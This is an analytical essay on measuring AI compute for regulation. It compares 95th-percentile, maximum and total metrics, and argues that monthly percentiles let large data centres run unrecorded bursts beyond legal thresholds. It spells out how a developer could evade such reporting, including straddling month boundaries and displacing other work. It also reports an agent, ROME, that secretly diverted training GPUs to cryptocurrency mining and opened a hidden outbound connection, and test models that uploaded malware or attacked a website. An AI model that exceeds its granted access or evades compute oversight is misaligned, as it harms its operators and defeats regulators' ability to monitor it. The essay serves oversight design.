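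Real fleets also run many other jobs. DeepSeek's figures for V3 leave out its earlier research and trial runs, which can use more compute than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs made up 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The estimates have wide margins of error and measure spending rather than operations. But they suggest that a meter on a whole fleet would mostly record experiments and other development work, and that V3's dedicated cluster is an unusually simple case.

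### What interruptions look like

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, gives the elapsed time of a training run, including crashes and restarts. The developers had a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and their largest model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning version.

Pretraining ran for 9.5 days on 512 chips and then for 35 days on 1,024. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the model could have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in that time. It processed 5.5 trillion, about a fifth fewer, because of crashes and other engineering problems.

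Post-training was more uneven. The developers first tried four settings in parallel for 36 hours, on 256 chips each, and then spent about 12 hours on evaluation and related work. In the next stage, a full set of trials needed only about 18 hours but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to stability problems. After the first release, the developers continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved model, Olmo 3.1 Think.

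Nearly all of these irregularities are dips, because a crashed run leaves its chips idle. The carriers' rule discards only the highest readings, so it keeps the dips, but they don't change the result. The cluster ran at 1,024 chips for well over half of the 56 days, so P95 would be 1,024 even if every lost hour in pretraining were logged as zero.

That stability also means that very little data is enough to support the figure. On a log as flat as V3's, P95 would stay at 2,048 even if the meter failed and recorded zeros for nine of every ten readings. A regulator could therefore trust the figure despite a poor meter, but could not use it to check whether the meter had been running.

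### The case for a percentile

A percentile of chips in use would be easy to report, because cloud providers already record chip numbers for billing and nobody would have to estimate utilisation. That estimate can change a total considerably. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal and other professional work, calculates training compute with a separate utilisation for each stage, and the result is about 2.2 times what a uniform 30 percent would give. Its estimate for one stage of reinforcement learning is 35 percent, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. However, a total in GPU-hours does not require a utilisation estimate either.

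The 95th percentile resists bad readings, which is a strong reason to prefer it to the maximum but a weaker reason to prefer it to the total. If the meter on V3's cluster had recorded ten times the true number of chips for a single five-minute interval, the maximum would have jumped to 20,480 chips, but the total would have risen by less than 0.1 percent. A single reading would have to be thousands of times too high to distort the total badly, and comparing that reading with the number of installed chips would reveal the error.

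Brief tests give a similar result. If DeepSeek had borrowed another 2,048 chips for one day to check that its software worked at twice the scale, the maximum would have doubled, the total would have risen by about 2 percent, and P95 would not have changed. P95 is a sensible measure for a regulator who wants to know the scale at which a developer normally works. The total does not show that scale, because a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running longer.

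A single trimmed figure would also protect trade secrets. A competitor with a full log of V3 and R1 could see when DeepSeek moved from 2,048 chips to 512 and how long each round of reinforcement learning lasted. It could then judge how much of its own budget to spend on the same method. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. They propose giving independent auditors access to private information, including how a company allocates its compute, and publishing only summaries or redacted reports. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full reports.

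Secrecy is a reason to publish one figure instead of a log, but that figure could equally be a total. P95 may even reveal more in one respect, because for a run with steady usage it equals the size of the cluster, which outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI, using satellite images among other evidence, estimated that the cluster for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had between 40,000 and 100,000 chips. If an auditor is going to see the whole log anyway, secrecy is no reason to trim the auditor's copy.

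### Post-training since R1

DeepSeek's figures date from a time when post-training took a small share of training compute. V3's post-training took 0.2 percent of its GPU-hours, and R1 brought the share to about 5 percent. Outsiders knew little about OpenAI's first reasoning models, from late 2024 and early 2025, so Epoch AI assumed a wide range for their extra training, between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute. A year later, the 21-day run for Olmo 3.1 Think used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly a ninth of what the base model took.

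Some later figures are much higher. In *Thomson*, the developers started from an existing open model, continued its pretraining on specialist documents and then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning, counting the chips that graded the model's answers, took 44 percent of the reported FLOP and 57 percent of the GPU-hours. Both figures exclude the original model's pretraining, which another developer had done, so they overstate reinforcement learning's share of the model's total training compute.

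*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on the best way to divide a fixed budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. These models are tiny compared with V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The upward trend was more robust than the exact percentages, and results changed little when the split was somewhat off the best value.

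The evidence from the companies with the largest budgets is less direct. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On this account, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports second-hand that Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, used more compute in post-training than in the pretraining of its base model. If so, post-training was more than half of the total.

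The growth of post-training changes one of the results from DeepSeek. R1 was below P95 because it used a quarter as many chips as pretraining, but a developer can give reinforcement learning more chips than pretraining. In *Thomson*, the continued pretraining ran on 128 chips for 284 hours, and the second round of reinforcement learning ran on 256 chips for 137 hours, counting the graders. That second round is 27 percent of the whole log, too much for the rule to discard, so it sets P95 at 256 chips.

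The result is less certain when measured in FLOP/s. At its estimated utilisation of 56 percent, the second round of reinforcement learning ran at about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, compared with about 2.4 × 10^17 for the continued pretraining. But the utilisation estimate has a margin of 19 percentage points, and at the low end reinforcement learning drops to 2.1 × 10^17, so pretraining sets P95 instead. Denain and Wu assume an even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, between 5 and 20 percent, because much of it consists of generating answers. A rule would have to specify whether it counted chips or operations, since that choice can change which stage of a project sets P95.

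A stage can account for a larger share of the work without changing the P95 figure. Suppose DeepSeek had kept training R1 on 512 chips until it had used as many GPU-hours as V3. This would have taken about 227 days and made reasoning half of the total work. V3's 57 days at 2,048 chips would still have filled a fifth of the samples, so P95 for the whole period would still have been 2,048. If DeepSeek had instead used 4,096 chips for R1's actual 147,000 GPU-hours, it would have finished in just under 36 hours, within the 5% of a month that the rule ignores.

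P95 also doesn't show how long the run lasted. If the second round of reinforcement learning in *Thomson* had lasted 20 hours instead of 137, P95 would still have been 256 chips.

Post-training has also moved some of the work to other companies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A meter at Moonshot would have recorded the pretraining, and one at Cursor the later training. Adding the two totals in FLOP would give the cumulative training compute of Composer 2.5, but adding the two percentiles would not.

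## What 36 uncounted hours are worth on a gigawatt data centre

DeepSeek would have needed 4,096 chips to fit R1's training into the 36 hours that a monthly P95 ignores. The largest data centres now have the computing capacity of about a million such chips and can therefore fit far bigger jobs into the same 36 hours.

The free allowance is 432 samples of 300 seconds each, or 129,600 seconds. The compute it can hold depends on the cluster:

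uncounted compute = peak rate × utilisation × 129,600 s.

The effective rate is the peak rate multiplied by the utilisation. At an effective rate of 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a data centre can perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in the 36 uncounted hours. At 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, it can perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes a utilisation of 40 percent when estimating how large a cluster a training run needs. At that utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, can perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the 36 uncounted hours, half of the EU threshold.

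### The largest data centre in late 2026

By electrical power, the largest site is the one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), comes second at 946 megawatts. But Colossus 2 gets more computing out of each watt and has the larger capacity. The chip figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lead to the uncounted compute as follows:

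| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Company filing: 110,000, then another 110,000, then at least 220,000 | about 440,000 |
| H100 equivalents | Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s | 1,112,000 |
| Peak rate, 8-bit | 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second per H100 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Peak rate, 16-bit | Half the 8-bit rate | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Effective rate | 40 percent utilisation | 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
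| Uncounted compute | 129,600 seconds | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The number of bits determines how precisely a chip stores each number. Chips work faster with fewer bits, but the results are less exact. Training usually uses 16 bits.

At this rate, Colossus 2 would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours and 10^26 in about 63 hours. The same calculation for New Carlisle, which Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts at 818,000 H100 equivalents, gives 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 36 hours. A gigawatt of computing equipment could therefore perform roughly 4 to 6 × 10^25 uncounted FLOP a month, depending on the chips.

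The capacity figures are estimates, but Epoch AI expects those for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Utilisation is a bigger source of uncertainty. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, although they chose that range for the H800, which has slower connections than the H100. At 15 percent, the allowance on Colossus 2 would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still about twice the EU threshold. Training at 8-bit precision, as MiniMax did with its M2 model, would raise the total, and Colossus 2 would then need a utilisation of only 35 percent to reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 hours.

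At 45 percent utilisation, Colossus 2 would reach an effective rate of about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At that rate, it could perform 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the 36 uncounted hours, and would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five and a half hours.

### Growth since 2023

In 2023 the allowance was worth very little. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March of that year, on around 25,000 A100 chips. In 36 hours at 40 percent utilisation, that cluster could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The later rows of this table use Epoch AI's estimates for the record-holding site at each date:

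| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Uncounted in 36 hours (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster | 7,900 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 37 days |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 70 hours |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 35 hours |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 | 370,000 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 19 hours |
| New Carlisle, March 2026 | 690,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10 hours |
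| Colossus 2, mid-2026 | 1,112,000 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 6 hours |
| Colossus 2, early 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 9.4 × 10^25 | 4 hours |

In 2023, the carriers' rule would have exempted compute equal to about a twenty-fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on a cluster like GPT-4's. The allowance passed the threshold in February 2025, when Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips, and by mid-2026 it would have been nearly six times the threshold at the largest site. If Epoch AI's projections hold, it will pass 10^26 FLOP in October 2027 at a Google site called Goodnight.

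Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The trend rests on only ten observations, and simulating errors in the data gave growth rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Pilz and colleagues found slower growth of about 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025. At any of these rates, the compute that a record site can perform in a fixed number of uncounted hours soon exceeds a fixed FLOP threshold.

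A developer that reported one percentile for its whole fleet would have a larger monthly allowance than it would for any one site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Its fleet-wide allowance would have grown from 5 × 10^24 to 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP over that period. However, that capacity is spread over many places, so a single training run could not easily use all of it.

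### Longer and shorter windows

A carrier's window is a month because it sends monthly bills. A regulator might prefer annual reports, which are less work for everyone, but the allowance grows with the window. At 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s:

| Reporting window | Free allowance | Uncounted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 72 minutes | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| One week | 8.4 hours | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 36 hours | 6.5 × 10^25 |
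| 90 days | 4.5 days | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| One year | 18 days | 7.9 × 10^26 |

A year's allowance would be more than enough for the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the run would take less than 12 days.

Monthly reporting exempts almost as many hours a year as annual reporting, but in blocks of 36 hours. This makes a long run harder to hide, though not impossible. A developer can save a partly trained model, stop, and continue the next month. It can also use two allowances back to back by starting a day and a half before the end of one month and finishing a day and a half into the next. The data centre would perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in those 72 hours, and both monthly figures would omit them.

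The window would have to be shorter than about four and a half days to keep the allowance below 10^25 FLOP at this rate. The regulator would then receive about 80 figures a year from each site, and more as clusters grew. Reports that frequent would start to resemble the log that a percentile is supposed to replace.

### When the cluster is already busy

These calculations assume that a developer can sharply raise a site's rate of use for 36 hours. The best objection is that large clusters have little room for such a jump, because leaving chips idle is too expensive. Denain and Wu price a chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00, so keeping all of Colossus 2 idle for the other 684 hours of the month would waste $1.1 billion to $2.3 billion. Demand is also strong. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30 percent that year, and that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of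 Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

If 90 percent of Colossus 2 is always busy, running the remaining tenth for 36 hours would add only 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A burst on spare chips could reach 10^25 FLOP only if about 18 percent of the site were idle beforehand, which a company that sells computing time has good reason to avoid.

But a developer does not need spare chips if it can interrupt other work. In Denain and Wu's figures, most spending on research compute went on experiments, generating training data and other work that can usually wait a day or two. If a developer pauses this work and trains a model on the same chips, the number of chips in use stays the same, so there is no peak for the rule to exclude.

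The objection is therefore right about the site's P95, which would be 440,000 chips both in a month of experiments and in a month with a large training run. But the regulator could not tell from this figure that the developer had switched from one to the other. The site's total chip-hours would not change either, so any figure for a whole site has this weakness.

Usage could still peak if it is measured in operations instead of busy chips, because generating text usually achieves a lower utilisation than pretraining. Suppose Colossus 2 spends most of a month generating answers at 10 percent utilisation, or 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, then switches to pretraining at 40 percent for 36 hours. The rate quadruples while the number of busy chips stays the same. This raises the month's total FLOP by 15 percent, but P95 stays at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s because the rule discards the whole pretraining run.

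A regulator could ask for a separate figure for each project. This would solve the problem if the figures were totals, because the 36-hour run would appear as 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP even if it displaced other work. Percentiles for each project would make the problem worse. The project's log for the month would contain 432 high samples and 8,208 zeros, so its P95 would be zero. The same would be true of any project that ran for 36 hours or less, whatever its size.

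The regulator could leave out the zeros by starting and ending the window with the project, but a steady run would then have the same P95 however long it lasted, as was the case for V3.

A developer may not be able to take over a whole site. Colossus 2, for example, has three users (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor), and each can interrupt only its own work. But a user with 18 percent of the site could still reach 10^25 FLOP in 36 hours.

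### How long training runs last

All known frontier training runs have lasted far longer than 36 hours. DeepSeek pretrained V3 for about 54 days, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release, and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably in about 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI suggests that developers might then add chips faster, which would make the 36 uncounted hours worth more.

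Developers could already finish a training run sooner by giving it more of their chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company-owned clusters between 2019 and 2025 consistently had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed. If the work divided perfectly, a run that took 90 days on a tenth of such a cluster would take nine days on all of it. Nine days is longer than the 36 hours that go uncounted in a month, but about half of the 18 days that would go uncounted in a year.

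Training cannot be divided perfectly among chips, because each update to the model starts from the result of the one before. More chips can speed up each update, but they cannot carry out successive updates at the same time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) examines this constraint for very large runs, assuming 20 tokens of training data per model parameter and about 4 million tokens per update. On those assumptions, a run of 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 3.4 million updates. The cluster would have to complete one every 2.3 seconds to finish in three months, or one every 38 milliseconds to finish in 36 hours.

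This is still about ten times slower than the minimum of 3.6 milliseconds set by delays inside and between the chips for a model with 100 blocks of layers. The more immediate problem is moving data between chips fast enough. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the largest run that a cluster can perform efficiently is proportional to the square of the time available. They put the limit at about 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run on ordinary connections. Thirty-six hours is a sixtieth of that time, so the limit falls by a factor of 3,600, to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

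A larger run would still be possible, but the chips would spend more time waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. By that rule, utilisation in a cluster twenty times too large for efficient training would drop from 40 percent to between 15 and 19 percent. Colossus 2 would then perform 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP within the allowance, about half the earlier estimate but still more than the EU threshold. Specialised connections would raise the limit about a hundredfold and remove most of this loss. Larger updates would do the same if the model still learned well from them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. The limits also matter much less for work that splits into independent pieces, such as generating training data.

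For now, the monthly allowance is too small for the largest pretraining runs. Repeating Grok 4's training in 36 hours would take nearly nine sites like Colossus 2, even at 40 percent utilisation. The allowance is enough for runs as large as the biggest ones from a few years ago. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could perform 23 runs as large as GPT-4's each month, or one every 31 hours. Colossus 2 has three times Fairwater Atlanta's capacity.

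## Short inference jobs with large consequences

Even a training run the size of GPT-4's occupies a very large data centre for hours. Someone who already has a finished model can get an important result with far fewer chips, sometimes in minutes. In October 2026, an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, solved a puzzle about a widely used cryptographic standard that had gone unsolved for more than 25 years. It took under half an hour, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). A five-minute meter would take six samples in that time, out of 8,640 in a 30-day month.

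### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Websites and software use elliptic curves to sign data, so that others can check where it came from. The US standards institute, NIST, published a set of curves for this purpose in 2000. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, the curves in question have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime and b is a constant that differs from curve to curve. To get b, the designers took an arbitrary number, the seed, and scrambled it with a hash function. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. If the agency had known of a weakness in some small class of curves, it could have tried one seed after another until it hit a weak curve.

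Jerry Solinas of the NSA later recalled hashing a joke sentence but could not remember the sentence. Others tried to guess it, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. An Anthropic employee then gave Claude the problem without mentioning the sentence.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the curves' origins as "It's just timestamps". Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result and describes the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The NSA started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejected candidates that gave invalid curves. The seed for P-256, one of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

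This was reassuring because, by Valsorda's estimate, the NSA could have chosen among at most about a billion seeds this way, and the most specific theory of a backdoor assumed about a trillion times as many. Anthropic told readers they did not need to do anything differently.

A figure for the compute is hard to find, and Valsorda gives none. But the description of the method is detailed enough to estimate the final search. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, each of them a possible starting time. The seed for the curve P-224 was the 7,026th candidate from its start, so checking every starting time that far takes

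63 × 10^6 × 7,026 × 20 ≈ 9 × 10^12 steps of the generator.

At a billion steps per second, a single processor core would finish in about two and a half hours, and a 96-core server in about a minute and a half. These times exclude Claude's own inference and any searches that failed. Cook points out that the job needed a lot of brute force, and that finding lost seeds is different from finding a weakness in a cipher.

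### Two attacks with a published price

Claude had already found weaknesses of that second kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affects a system in use. In about 60 hours, the model found a faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard. In about a week, it made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster.

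Anthropic estimates that each cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges customers, and says the AES work took a billion output tokens. If those prices at least cover the cost of the chips, they set an upper limit on the compute. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the low end of Denain and Wu's range, $100,000 rents about 67,000 chip-hours. H100 chips running at their peak rate for that many hours would perform 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2 percent of the EU's threshold. The actual compute is probably much lower, because chips generate text at a small fraction of their peak rate. Colossus 2 could supply 67,000 H100-hours in less than four minutes, which is shorter than one billing sample.

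### Four thousand mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

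OpenAI does not seem to have published how long the run took or how much compute it used. If each problem cost $100, the same conversion gives an upper limit of about 10^24 FLOP for the whole run. If each problem cost as much as the AES attack, the limit would be about 10^27 FLOP, roughly twice the estimated compute for Grok 4's training. An inference job can therefore be as large as a frontier training run, although there is no evidence that this one was.

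How the job would appear in a log is just as uncertain, because the problems do not depend on one another and OpenAI could have run them all at once or spread them over months.

### Factoring on idle machines

RSA encryption is safe only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips (GPUs) and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys.

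In this case, inference was used for the programming. The long computation was ordinary factoring software, which is neither training nor inference, so it would not fit in a report with only those two categories.

GPU-hours for the new records are hard to find, but the 2020 record gives a rough idea of the work involved. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that it took about 2,700 core-years on 2.1-gigahertz processors, spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months. That is about 1.8 × 10^20 clock cycles. By the standard formula for the method used in 2020, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work. Even at ten operations per cycle, factoring it would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or roughly an eight-hundredth of the EU threshold. Factoring also uses mostly whole-number arithmetic, so a strict count of floating-point operations could leave out most of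 the work.

### What each figure would have shown

Suppose each job had run on a busy fleet the size of Colossus 2, with a 30-day reporting window. The total is in chip-hours, and the percentages are upper limits based on the prices above.

| Job | Five-minute samples | P95 | Maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve seeds | 6 | No visible change | No visible change | Less than a millionth more, even with 1,000 H100s |
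| HAWK attack | 720 | No visible change | No visible change | Less than 0.01 percent more |
| 4,000 mathematics problems | Not public | Rises if extra chips run for more than 36 hours | Rises if the extra chips run at the busiest time | 0.03 percent more at $100 per problem, 33 percent at $100,000 |
| RSA-896 | Not public | Little change if the job fills quiet periods | Little change if the job fills quiet periods | Rises by the GPU time used |

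The HAWK attack lasted longer than the 36 free hours, but it still does not show up in P95 because it was too small a part of the fleet's work. If the RSA job runs only when other work leaves chips free, then, unlike a peak, it raises the lowest readings and does not change the highest.

A separate log for each project would change some of these results. The seed job would have six readings above zero, so its P95 would be zero. The HAWK attack would have 720, so its P95 would be a rate at which it ran. Both would have a maximum above zero. But a regulator would have a maximum for every project on the fleet and couldn't tell from those figures which project was an attack on a signature scheme and which was a batch of translations.

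### Why the consequences do not follow the compute

A developer pays most of the cost of a model's abilities before anyone uses the model. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, 700 times the price of the HAWK attack. The developer pays for training once and can then use the model on any number of problems.

The problem a model works on matters more than how long it spends on it. OpenAI's model made progress on about one in eleven of the problems it received, and the failed attempts also used compute. Claude's first attempts at AES also produced nothing, because it treated an improvement as impossible. According to Anthropic, a researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and Claude rewrote its instructions to search for genuinely new ideas. The chips did the same kind of work before and after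 that message.

The harm also depends on the target. HAWK is only a candidate standard, so its designers can respond before anyone relies on it. The same 60 hours spent on a scheme already in use could have caused an emergency. If the NSA had planted a weakness in its curves, half an hour of searching might have exposed something an attacker could exploit, and the log would have contained the same six readings.

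A finished attack may also need very little compute. The released attack code for HAWK-256, the smallest version, is expected to recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Running it requires neither the model nor an AI data centre.

To recognise one of these jobs, someone has to look at what the model was doing, because compute statistics don't include the question, the answer or the target. Even a complete log of compute use would not help much more than a percentile, since it would record the same chips doing the same kind of arithmetic.

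### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a team training a model called ROME on Alibaba Cloud traced unauthorised compute use to the model itself. ROME was built to act as an agent, running code and using software tools to complete tasks. During reinforcement learning, it diverted some of the GPUs provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Neither action was requested in its tasks.

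Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the first alerts, flagging both attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the alerts' timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs also contained the commands, which is fairly direct evidence of the agent's role.

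*Let It Flow* does not give the amount of GPU time lost to mining, and a compute report would probably not have revealed it. The GPUs already belonged to the training run, so the number of chips in use, the P95 and the maximum would all have stayed the same. A total in GPU-hours would have counted the mining as training, while a total in FLOP might have made the run look smaller, because mining relies mainly on whole-number arithmetic.

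### Should compute rules cover inference?

Current thresholds count training compute, so they miss inference by design. Ansari argues that as gains in capability shift from training to use, governance has to shift too. Developers can let a model reason longer or make many attempts, give it tools and memory, or compress it to run on consumer hardware outside any data centre. Of four known ways to build a highly capable system while staying under a training threshold, Ansari identifies heavy use of inference as the only one that needs no extra training compute.

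Ansari then reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that the technology needed for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five. But the result assumes a cooperative company and users with limited skills. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself and wanted to evade the rules.

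Ansari also calls it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. The cases here support a weaker claim. OpenAI's mathematics run and the seed search both used unreleased models from leading developers, and there is no evidence that a small model would have done as well. A training threshold could well have identified those models for scrutiny, provided that it covered models in internal use. But a regulator would not have learned from it when someone used one of them on a cryptographic standard.

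The main objection to extending compute reports to inference is that there is too much inference, and nearly all of it is harmless. Ansari accepts much of this. Training customers are few, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by software. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

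Setting a minimum size for reportable jobs would not solve the problem. To catch the AES attack, a regulator would have to set the minimum at around $100,000 of use, so any company that spent that much on customer service would also have to report. The seed job would probably still fall below the minimum. Users could also split their work to stay under it, because a regulator could not tell from a compute log whether OpenAI's run was one job or 4,000.

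This is a good argument against reporting compute job by job, but a weaker one against examining what models do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for test runs in which models had reached the open internet. Anthropic found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. In one, a model uploaded a malicious software package, and in another, a model attacked a real company's website. A developer can search its own records this way and report the incidents without handing over every user's queries. But the regulator would have to trust the developer to search properly, and nobody could search the records of people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

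Compute reports could still help the regulator notice the largest inference jobs. If developers reported a separate total for internal inference, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes, a mathematics run that used as much compute as Grok 4's training would stand out, and the regulator could ask what it was for.

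## Compute laws that count the total or the capacity

The European Union and the United States have both drafted detailed rules for measuring AI compute, and neither set discards any readings. The EU adds up the operations that go into a model. A US proposal, which never took effect, would also have counted a cluster's maximum computing capacity, whether or not anyone used it.

### The EU's sum

The AI Act sets its threshold of 10^25 FLOP without explaining how to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a method. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer may work from the model's design, for instance with the rule of six operations per parameter per token that Epoch AI applied to V3. Or it may work from the hardware:

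C = N · L · H · U

This is the product of chips (N), seconds of use (L), peak rate per chip (H) and utilisation (U). If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

An annex gives eight examples without naming the models. Model H is a language model with a billion parameters, and its developer trained it for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. Taking a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and assuming a utilisation of 50 percent, the total is

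370,000 × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

(The annex rounds this to 6.5 × 10^23.) The GPU-hours already combine N and L, so the calculation doesn't need the number of chips or the length of the run. Here are three invented schedules for the same model, each in a 30-day month with no other work:

| Schedule | GPU-hours | Total (FLOP) | Maximum (chips) | P95 (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
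| 1,000 chips for 370 hours | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 chips for 340 hours, then 10,000 for 20 hours | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 18,500 chips for 20 hours | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 18,500 | 0 |

In the second schedule, the 340 quieter hours contribute 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP and the 20-hour burst contributes 3.6 × 10^23. The burst takes up 6 percent of the running time but supplies more than half of the total. The EU's sum includes every operation, including those in the burst, which P95 omits.

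The sum doesn't show when the burst happened or how intense it was, so all three schedules give the same figure. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers share the expected start and end dates of training as well as the expected FLOP. A regulator could then work out the average rate and would know roughly when the run took place, but still couldn't see a burst within it.

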